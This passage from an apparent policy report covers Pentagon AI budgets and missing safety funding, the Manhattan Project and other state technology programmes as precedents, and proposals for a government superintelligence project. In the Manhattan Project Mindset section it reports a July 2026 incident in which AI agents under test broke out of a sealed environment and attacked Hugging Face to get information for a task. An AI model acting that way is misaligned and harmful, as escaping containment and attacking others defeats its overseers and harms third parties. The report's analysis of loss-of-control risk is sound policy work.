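The department justifies the arsenal partly by saying that its offices have bought separate clusters of AI chips as they needed them, which it calls inefficient and unaffordable. The new system would have three levels: large government-owned data centres, regional centres alongside the combatant commands, and computers in containers for use near the fighting. Commercial suppliers would provide extra capacity at busy times, and the intelligence agencies would share the system.

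The plan also includes a "strategic training core", which could let the government train its own large AI models as well as run other people's, depending on how much of the equipment the core gets. The core could matter more than the drones for Singularity-level risks, because the department could use it to test dangerous systems somewhere more secure than a company's data centre, or to train a highly capable model in secret. The public documents do not specify which models the core would train, how large they would be or what safety tests they would have to pass.

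### Less for early research

The same request would cut science and technology (S&T) funding by 8%, from $27.8 billion in fiscal 2026 to $25.7 billion. Basic research, which was $2.7 billion in 2025, would fall from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion, and applied research would fall from $7.9 billion to $6.1 billion. Advanced technology development, the part closest to a finished weapon, would barely change, at about $17.4 billion.

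One of the department's two explanations was that it had received $6.2 billion of mandatory science and technology money in 2026, which let it start some work early. Without that money, the 2026 figure would have been $21.6 billion, and the 2027 request would look like an increase. This weakens any claim that the department is abandoning early research in general.

The department's other, less reassuring explanation is that it moved $1.5 billion out of what it called "underperforming and non-defense-specific research". Much research on controlling AI is not specific to defence, since hospitals and banks need it too. A manager cutting projects under that heading could easily choose one that studies whether language models deceive their testers.

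If Congress granted the whole request, S&T would make up 1.8% of the department's budget, and basic research about 0.14%. By the Overview Book's figures, S&T's share was 2.2% in fiscal 2025, already below the recommended 3%. Total spending would have risen by 68% in two years, while spending on basic research would have fallen by 22%.

### What Congress had done by December

Members of Congress from both parties accepted some of this agenda but rejected much of the method. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA in June 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July. Both would authorise the $1 billion of discretionary money requested for the DAWG, and the House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide it. The budget requested no discretionary money for the AI arsenal, so lawmakers had no such request to act on in these bills.

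The Senate Appropriations Committee went further in November with a bill that adds $3 billion of discretionary money for the DAWG's work and divides it among the services. With the original $1 billion, the group's work would receive about $4 billion, many times what the group received in 2026 but only 7% of what the department wanted. The Senate bill totals $1.072 trillion, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). As of 24 November, the House had passed three of the year's twelve regular appropriations bills and the Senate had passed none.

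One section of the Senate's NDAA would restrict money for the DAWG, and for the defence secretary's travel, until the department delivers reports that earlier laws required. Those reports need not concern safety, but legislators could hold up a favoured programme in the same way to obtain an assessment of AI risks.

The November 2026 elections made the full request even less likely to pass. Democrats won both chambers and will take over in January, when they could rewrite any unfinished spending bills. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reports that Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, expects a total closer to $1 trillion. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee has talked of a $1 trillion cap. A $1 trillion budget would be well above the $857.6 billion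 of discretionary money enacted for 2026, but slightly below the department's 2026 total including reconciliation money.

Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says that if the mandatory request fails, Congress will have to rewrite much of the discretionary budget to fit in the priorities from that request. Drones, AI computers, and science and technology would then compete with ships, aircraft and pay.

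The government was running on stopgap funding at roughly 2026 levels, due to expire on 11 December. At that level the DAWG would get little more than its $225.9 million for the year, and the $4.2 billion AI line, as a new programme, could not start without an exception. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes the exceptions the White House requested for a longer stopgap, lasting until 31 March. They include munitions production, a new battleship, over $20 billion for submarines and $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield. The summary mentions none for AI, though the full list may include some.

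Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth still treated AI as urgent on 5 December, when he asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. He may have meant AI in general, since the government now uses "Super Intelligence" in that sense. Either way, he was warning about falling behind, and he proposed more capability as the remedy.

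### Compared with the companies and other countries

Even the Pentagon's full AI request of $58.5 billion is only 7.9% of the about $740 billion that four private companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists this planned capital spending as about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

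The comparison overstates the Pentagon's relative spending because the Pentagon's figure includes running costs and a multi-year investment, although some of the companies' money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The $33.7 billion of procurement in the sovereign AI request is a closer match for capital spending. It equals 4.6% of the four companies' spending, or about 17 days' worth. Without the $46 billion that depended on reconciliation, the AI request is $12.5 billion, or 1.7% of the companies' spending.

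During the Cold War the Pentagon could influence computing because it was the field's main funder. Spending equal to 2% or even 8% of these companies' capital spending is too little to give it that influence over the whole industry now. Safety research is a much smaller field, so a few hundred million dollars could still change it a great deal.

China's government announces a total defence budget but no figure for AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is old and cannot cover secret contracts or research inside state laboratories.

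European figures are public but too broad to isolate spending on AI. Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) promised at least 10% of the equipment budget for novel technologies and at least £400 million a year for a new innovation organisation, but gave no separate total for AI. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund gave it just under €8 billion for seven years, with 4% to 8% for disruptive technologies of every kind. That share is at most about €90 million a year, compared with the $2.2 billion the Pentagon requested for AI research in 2027. EU governments also run their own programmes, so the fund understates what Europe spends.

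The published figures therefore cannot show who is ahead. The Pentagon nevertheless justifies its arsenal in the Overview Book as a way to "win the AI arms race". In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that believes its lead is small takes fewer precautions, so a mistaken belief about Chinese spending could increase the danger.

### Looking for safety money

The published AI total of $58.5 billion has no separate item for safety or assurance, the work of checking that an AI system will behave as intended. The department certainly spends something on this work. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* describes assurance tools and a Responsible AI toolkit inside a much broader budget line, and the department was merging that work with other activities.

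Spending $100 million on assurance would take up 0.17% of the department's AI request, and spending all of the unexplained $1.2 billion on it would take up 2%. The total share could exceed 2%, because the $2.2 billion for AI research and the $6.8 billion for putting AI to use may also include some assurance work. Most of this work would concern reliability and bias in today's systems, which overlaps only partly with preventing a loss of control.

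The department does promise money to evaluate AI tools and test autonomous systems, but its Overview Book gives no amount. The stated purpose is to "expedite delivery" and to drop models that perform badly. Such evaluations could still catch a dangerous fault, but the people running them would have little reason to look for one that appears only in much more capable systems.

The request would also cut funding for Operational Test and Evaluation, which pays for independent checks on whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The office received $336.1 million in fiscal 2026, and the Department of War requested $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds, while seeking 63% more for RDT&E as a whole. The department may have moved some of the testing to other accounts, and this office never specialised in AI. Even so, independent testers would have less money of their own while the number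 of autonomous weapons rose sharply.

Some far larger sums than these are in budget lines whose names don't mention AI. The $29.5 billion for AI computing is in a line called "Major Equipment, OSD", which also holds $1 billion for a government investment fund, so a search of the line names for "AI" would miss nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI request. A further $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" is under "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", and the Department of War describes it publicly only as money to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". Further details are classified. The money could fund work on stopping a rogue AI system, but nobody outside the classified hearings can check.

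War games and conditions on purchases are even harder to find in the budget, because neither needs its own line. The budget is strong evidence that the Pentagon wants far more AI capability, but much weaker evidence about the precautions it takes with what it buys.

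## The atomic bomb and other state technology projects as case histories

Histories can sometimes show why a government decided to pay for something, which budget documents seldom do. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the clearest case of outsiders persuading a government to fund a technology with no precedent. A few physicists, several of them refugees with no official standing, began lobbying in 1939. By 1945 the United States had spent about $2 billion on it and had destroyed two Japanese cities with the bombs.

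### From a letter to an army project

In March 1939, a few months after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, George Pegram of Columbia University made the first approach to the armed forces. He telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its staff to meet the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Navy expressed interest and asked for news of any progress but did nothing more, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official 1945 account.

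Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, then tried to reach President Franklin Roosevelt. He and his colleague Eugene Wigner went to Albert Einstein, whose signature would attract more attention than theirs. In a letter dated 2 August, Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany might be working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October, after the outbreak of war delayed him, according to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. The Library of Congress (2020) recounts that Sachs read it to Roosevelt and stressed how dangerous the research could be in German hands.

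Roosevelt approved research that month because he thought the country could not risk Hitler being the only one with such bombs, according to an Energy Department history, OSTI's *Einstein Letter*. Nobody had yet shown that a bomb would work. A famous signatory, a messenger with access to the president and an identifiable enemy were enough to get the proposal heard.

Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, made up of Lyman Briggs, who ran the Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and Navy. Smyth records that it met on 21 October and reported on 1 November. By Szilard's later account, the Army's member told the physicists that morale wins wars, not weapons, and Wigner replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. The physicists got only $6,000 for uranium and graphite, and the money arrived in February 1940.

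For well over a year after that, the American effort stayed small. The main difficulty was that nobody in Washington knew how much uranium a bomb would need, and no aircraft could carry a bomb that needed many tons. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, might be enough. A British government committee code-named MAUD examined the idea and concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material could be ready by the end of 1943.

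The British sent their findings to Briggs, who locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, another physicist from Birmingham, discovered this when he visited the United States that August, and began lobbying American scientists. The findings reached Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the chemist who worked with him. The Nuclear Museum describes the MAUD report as the proof they had been waiting for. Bush took the case to Roosevelt in October, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences under the physicist Arthur Compton confirmed by early December that a bomb could theoretically be built in time for the war. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, nobody in the government seriously argued against a large programme.

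A research office could not build factories the size of towns, so the Army took over the project in 1942. General Leslie Groves took command in September and within days got it the highest priority rating for scarce materials. At its peak the project employed around 130,000 people. The final cost of about $2 billion was more than 300,000 times the first grant. The Army hid the money in broad budget lines, and only a few congressional leaders learned what it was for.

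This history fits Posen's theory of military change better than Rosen's, because civilians intervened under the threat of war and did not wait for junior officers to be promoted. It is less certain how much credit the letter deserves. The Nuclear Museum calls it vital because Roosevelt acted on it quickly, but the committee he set up spent very little and then held back the British evidence. The MAUD report might well have reached Bush without the letter, and large-scale work might have begun at about the same time. Unlike the letter, the report estimated how much material a bomb would need, how large the explosion would be and how soon a bomb could be ready, in a form that other physicists could check.

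The fear behind the letter turned out to be mistaken: the German programme had little government support and never came close to a bomb. Similarly, an official who argues today that a rival is about to build superintelligence may get funding whether or not the claim is true.

### Whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The physicists also had to consider whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the energy released made the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Compton, then his superior. Hans Bethe, another theorist in the group, soon concluded that such a reaction could not happen.

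A reaction spreads through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. It loses energy mainly through radiation from the fast-moving electrons in very hot air, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. Wherever they were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for instance that colliding nitrogen nuclei reacted far more readily than anyone expected. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the ratio fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. A bomb would have had to split more than a thousand tonnes of material completely to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature. The first test bomb, Trinity, contained about six kilograms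 of plutonium. In a region that large, the electrons would also pass extra energy to the radiation through an effect that Compton had discovered, which would stop the reaction.

Bethe reached the same answer with a simpler argument. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, he compared the material around a bomb with the inside of a star, where conditions favour nuclear reactions more. Even there, the reaction between protons and carbon is so slow that the sun would need several million years to use up its carbon.

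LA-602 is dated more than a year after Trinity, so it cannot show exactly what the physicists knew when they set off the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, thinks they probably used similar reasoning, and mentions an unpublished 1943 report that he has not seen. He also points out that LA-602 ends cautiously, with a last page that allows for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way and calls further work "highly desirable". In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein notes that Teller wanted to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt.

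It is much less clear how large a risk the project's leaders would have accepted. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled deciding that nobody must make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. He gave no number. The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him, and later writers disagree about what it was:

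- Nautilus reports a limit, set in advance, of less than three chances in a million.
- Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million.

These figures differ by a factor of nine, and a limit on acceptable risk is different from an estimate of the actual risk. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe rejected the number altogether because he held that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable.

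The doubtful number has nevertheless entered the debate about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, states as fact that Compton set a limit of three in a million, and proposes keeping the tolerated risk of losing control of AI near that level. The target may be sensible, but it needs a better argument than this precedent and a way to measure the risk to within a few parts in a million, which nobody has for AI.

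The procedure in the 1940s had merits. An insider raised the danger early, his superiors listened, and a few theorists could work on it at almost no cost. But the people who checked the calculation also wanted to build the bomb. A comment on Wellerstein's blog cites Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* for the claim that no record shows the scientists telling civilian leaders about the question. Before the underwater test of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman objected that even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was hard to justify. His letter reached Groves, but Wellerstein found no clear sign that it changed anything.

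Later work confirmed that the physicists were right. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans would burn only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. Weapons designers could still make serious mistakes about fusion. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel.

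The risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was unusually easy to assess, because it depended on a few quantities that physicists could measure or overestimate to be safe. No comparable calculation exists for whether an AI system far more intelligent than its makers would remain under their control.

### One success and two disappointments

The Manhattan Project succeeded, which is one reason people keep invoking it. Other large military bets turned out differently.

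The Global Positioning System (GPS) and the ARPANET are the usual examples of military projects that became useful to almost everyone. In the early 1970s the Navy and the Air Force had rival plans for navigation satellites. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's research director, backed a single system. A review panel turned down an Air Force version, and the Pentagon then approved a joint one in December 1973. Its programme director, Colonel Bradford Parkinson, summed up its purpose as dropping five bombs in the same hole and building a cheap receiver. The first satellite went up in 1978 and the full system was working in 1995, at a cost of more than $10 billion.

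GPS was nobody's top priority, so officials in the defence secretary's office had to keep the programme alive. The Air Force had to pay for most of it but cared more about aircraft. Civilian use came largely from later decisions. President Reagan promised civilians free access in 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, and President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal in 2000.

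The nuclear-powered aircraft had much keener backers. From 1946 the Air Force, later joined by the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to build a bomber that could stay in the air for days. A converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a small working reactor on board, but the reactor never powered the engines. The shielding needed to protect the crew made the aircraft too heavy to perform well, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material over a wide area. Long-range missiles and in-flight refuelling also removed most of the need for it. The programme survived these objections partly because of fear that the Soviet Union was ahead. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* falsely reported that the Soviets were already flying such a bomber. President Kennedy cancelled the American project in 1961, after fifteen years and about $1 billion.

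The Strategic Defense Initiative was even more expensive. In a March 1983 speech that surprised much of the Pentagon, Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Teller had lobbied him for such a defence. Teller and Wood, the co-author of the 1979 study of burning oceans, were promoting a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons work at Livermore, resigned his post in 1985 because he thought they were overselling the laser. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel concluded that directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, needed at least another decade of research before anyone could tell whether they would work against missiles.

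The Strategic Defense Initiative had cost about $30 billion by the time the Clinton administration closed it in 1993. It had produced no shield against a Soviet attack, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. An attacker could also add warheads and decoys more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. Some of the research went into later, smaller missile defences. Supporters also credit the programme with frightening Soviet leaders into concessions, which historians dispute.

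Sachs got a hearing from Roosevelt in 1939, and Teller got one from Reagan more than forty years later. But in 1941 other physicists could check the central numbers for the bomb and confirmed them, while the laser's promoters had no comparable result.

### How much four cases can prove

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The Manhattan Project disproves the claim that governments never fund a weapon that exists only on paper, and the nuclear aircraft programme disproves the claim that military funding always produces something useful if it continues long enough. Cases can also reveal mechanisms that a table of spending would not show, such as the role of the MAUD estimate.

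These case histories cannot show how likely such projects are to succeed, because four famous programmes are not a random sample and nobody has counted the letters to presidents that were ignored. An official who reads only about successes will overestimate the chance of success, and one who reads only about wasted money will underestimate it. Economists who have measured the effects of wartime research across many places and firms can say more about its average effects. The selection bias is most severe for catastrophes that would have killed everyone. A commenter on Wellerstein's blog points out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone able to look back must be on a planet that survived.

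All four programmes also bought capability. The Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to protect people from an enemy's weapons, not from its own technology. The work on atmospheric ignition comes nearest in these histories to research on a Singularity-level risk, and it never needed its own budget line. Precedents for funding a dangerous technology are therefore much easier to find than precedents for paying to make one safe.

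### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for the first kind of spending. The leading recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Congress would give the executive branch power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, equivalent to the one Groves used in 1942. DX is the highest priority in military purchasing and obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders first.

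The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. Yet its recommendation has no cost estimate, and neither of the two specific actions concerns keeping such a system under control.

It also assumes a race that may not exist in the form the commission feared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and advises the United States to avoid provoking it. This judgement could be wrong, because outsiders cannot see secret Chinese programmes. American scientists made the opposite mistake when they overestimated the German threat, which led them to build a bomb that Germany would not have built.

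The comparison with the 1940s is weak in other respects. Bush could tell Roosevelt roughly how much material a bomb needed, but nobody can give a president the equivalent figure for superintelligence. The funding also differs. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, which is about right for its most expensive year. The same share today would be about $125 billion a year, more than double the Pentagon's whole AI request for 2027. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about six times that $125 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in an October 2026 column published in Arabic under a title meaning "AI is not the new Manhattan Project", argues that the state ran the bomb project, while businessmen with large conflicts of interest are driving AI. A government project would therefore begin by buying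 or commandeering what companies already have.

A finished bomb also stays where its owners put it. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons contrasts the guards and locks around nuclear weapons with an AI business that depends on rapid, wide distribution. She describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for a task. Unlike the Manhattan Project, a secret AI project would have to contain a system that might try to escape.

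### The Genesis Mission

The White House adopted the comparison a year after the commission's report. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Energy Department in charge of linking government supercomputers and scientific data, training AI models on them, and applying the results to at least twenty national problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and microchips. The order mentions an AI race, but the programme aims to use AI for science, not to build AGI.

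The awards bear this out. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year, using "Super Intelligence" simply to mean AI. A batch of twelve larger ones shared $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. They include a computer model of a fusion machine, a search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and an AI assistant for running particle accelerators.

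The funding looks even less like the 1940s. Groves drew on hidden wartime appropriations, while Trump's order depends on what Congress openly provides. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. The Manhattan Project cost more than $30 billion in today's money, while about fifteen agencies have committed over $5 billion to Genesis. Companies have promised $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and access to their models. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, says a shortage of money limits it. In Zhang's (2026) interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

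A president can therefore invoke the Manhattan Project without getting funding on that scale. Gil has a popular comparison but lacks the war and the checked technical case that Roosevelt had in 1942, and has to ask Congress in person for more money.

### Sabotage and the option of stopping

Hendrycks and colleagues object that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack. They imagine a compound in the American desert, full of chips that the government has requisitioned and staffed by researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. China could watch it by satellite. Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project because the United States might dominate China permanently if it succeeded, and China might not survive if the Americans lost control of the superintelligence. They could start with spies and tampering, then move on to cyberattacks on cooling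 and power, and finally to missiles. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that this stand-off already exists and could delay superintelligence, provided each side knows the other is ready to act.

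Nuclear history supports them only partly. In wartime, in February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at Vemork that supplied heavy water to German nuclear researchers. In peacetime, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and the United States did not attack the Soviet programme before its first test in 1949, even though it had the only atomic bombs. Leaders may be just as reluctant to bomb a data centre, especially if they cannot tell how close it is to superintelligence. The objection also applies to private projects, because a company's data centre that was about to produce superintelligence would alarm China as much as a government's would.

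*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, rivals would have reason to go to war to prevent it, and losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing to an enemy. Even a project that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power at home. A state could avoid the risk of war only if its rivals did not realise what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. Secrecy largely protected the Manhattan Project from Germany and Japan, although Soviet spies got inside it. A project that needs some of the world's largest data centres could hardly be kept secret.

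Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other was holding back too. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it were sure the other was holding back. A trust dilemma makes verification the priority, and defence and intelligence agencies could pay for research on verification. But the conclusion depends on leaders seeing the danger to themselves, and a leader who thinks loss of control is very unlikely may still prefer to win the race.

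*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the leaders of any government AGI project keep the option of giving up the race if strong evidence shows they cannot build AGI safely. They would need a way to pause the work in an emergency and a plan for negotiating with rivals. Someone would also have to be willing to use that option, and the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. This removed the reason Einstein had given Roosevelt for the project, but the work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because of the news, but almost all his colleagues stayed. In July 1945 Szilard gathered about seventy signatures on a petition urging restraint in using the bomb against Japan, but it never reached President Truman.

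## How military money shaped AI research from the 1950s to the 2000s

The American armed forces became used to funding scientists during the Second World War, and their money largely supported AI's growth, though not its start. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field. Bell Laboratories and IBM contributed researchers and prestige. IBM then lost enthusiasm, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, but the Air Force and the Navy kept funding the field.

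Military funders did not ask AI researchers for much at first. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, with Air Force money and partly on an Air Force computer at RAND. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of his mathematics students.

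### The Navy and the perceptron

Wolfe's *Defending Cold War Science* cites estimates that the Office of Naval Research alone supplied more than three-quarters of federal investment in scientific research in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Half of the office's research and development money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science*.

One of its projects was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. After a wrong answer it adjusts the weights. In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters a simulated version that learned, after about fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy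 expected a later machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book proving that single-layer perceptrons cannot learn some tasks, including one as simple as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with several layers can, but no method for training them was widely known at the time. For more than a decade afterwards, most AI money went to programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Minsky's laboratory did this kind of work with Pentagon funding.

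Today's AI systems descend from Rosenblatt's approach, so this may have been the most important choice the military funders of AI made. Its effect is hard to judge, because computers in 1970 were far too slow to train a large neural network, regardless of funding.

### Licklider's office

In June 1961 ARPA, the agency later renamed DARPA, began a research programme on command and control, with $5.8 million and a large computer that the Air Force no longer needed. In October 1962 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, took charge of what became the Information Processing Techniques Office. He wanted computers that would answer people immediately and help them think. He later said that his office had really been running a programme in interactive computing, and that people in command and control did not share his belief that their field and interactive computing belonged together.

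Licklider looked for the best academic computer centres and gave a few of them large, loosely worded contracts. MIT's Project MAC, which worked on sharing one computer among many users, had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. The Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University) and Stanford received similar support, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) joined them in 1966. Newell recalled that before ARPA, such support "had not been in our wildest imaginings". The National Research Council concludes that for the first ten to fifteen years of this funding, leading researchers had essentially no need to produce immediate applications.

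Very few people had this freedom. Four institutions formed a top tier and about nine others a second, so a researcher elsewhere with a different idea of intelligence was much less likely to get a computer to test it on. The favoured centres also trained most of the next generation of researchers, who took their teachers' methods to other universities.

The same office built the ARPANET, which grew into the internet. Robert Taylor, the office's third director, had separate terminals in the Pentagon for computers at MIT, at Berkeley and in Santa Monica, and wanted one network to connect such machines. In 1966 he obtained $1 million from ARPA's director and recruited Lawrence Roberts to run the project. The network cut each message into small packets, sent them separately and put them back together at the other end. The first link, between the University of California, Los Angeles, and SRI,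 opened in October 1969. ARPA built the network mainly to let researchers share expensive computers, although a popular story holds that it was meant to survive a nuclear war.

### The turn to military relevance

The Vietnam War made Congress suspicious of the Pentagon's role in universities. In November 1969 it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to funding research with a "direct and apparent" use in a specific military function. The Pentagon transferred several of its basic computing programmes to the civilian National Science Foundation. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA's managers still had to explain what their research was for.

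Roberts, by then head of Licklider's old office, gave AI its own budget line at about the same time. Under Licklider it had been part of larger programmes, where few outsiders noticed it. The separate line let officials and legislators see what AI cost and ask what they were getting for it. In the early 1970s, funding for the leading centres at Carnegie, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, according to the National Research Council, but they faced growing demands for interim reports and tangible results.

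Robotics did lose military funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's science research council, and was especially harsh about robots. An American panel raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved funds from robotics to work with a clearer military mission. The shift hurt SRI, which had built Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own movements. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, denied that Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States.

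DARPA also began to want milestones. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes a Stanford proposal, rich in ideas, that had to be completely restructured to include them. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". Even Licklider, who returned to his old job in the 1970s, could not get approval for a new programme he proposed.

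A speech project shows how the new regime could end promising work. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to machines that understood continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers reduced this to 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system at least came close to the target and may have beaten it. Nobody could tell, because DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed in advance how to test the systems. DARPA dropped the planned second phase.

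The research continued after the programme ended. James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, had used hidden Markov models, which use statistics to find the most likely sequence of words and need no grammar rules. Two mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, also military-funded, usually get the credit for the theory. Baker and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems in 1982, later took DARPA contracts, and in 1997 sold a program that could take ordinary dictation.

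### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 DARPA went back to AI with far more money and a more ambitious plan to spend about $1 billion over ten years on machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. The fullest history of this effort is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned it but then cancelled the contract, because an incoming office director thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman saw more records than an outsider would have, but never all the ones they asked for.

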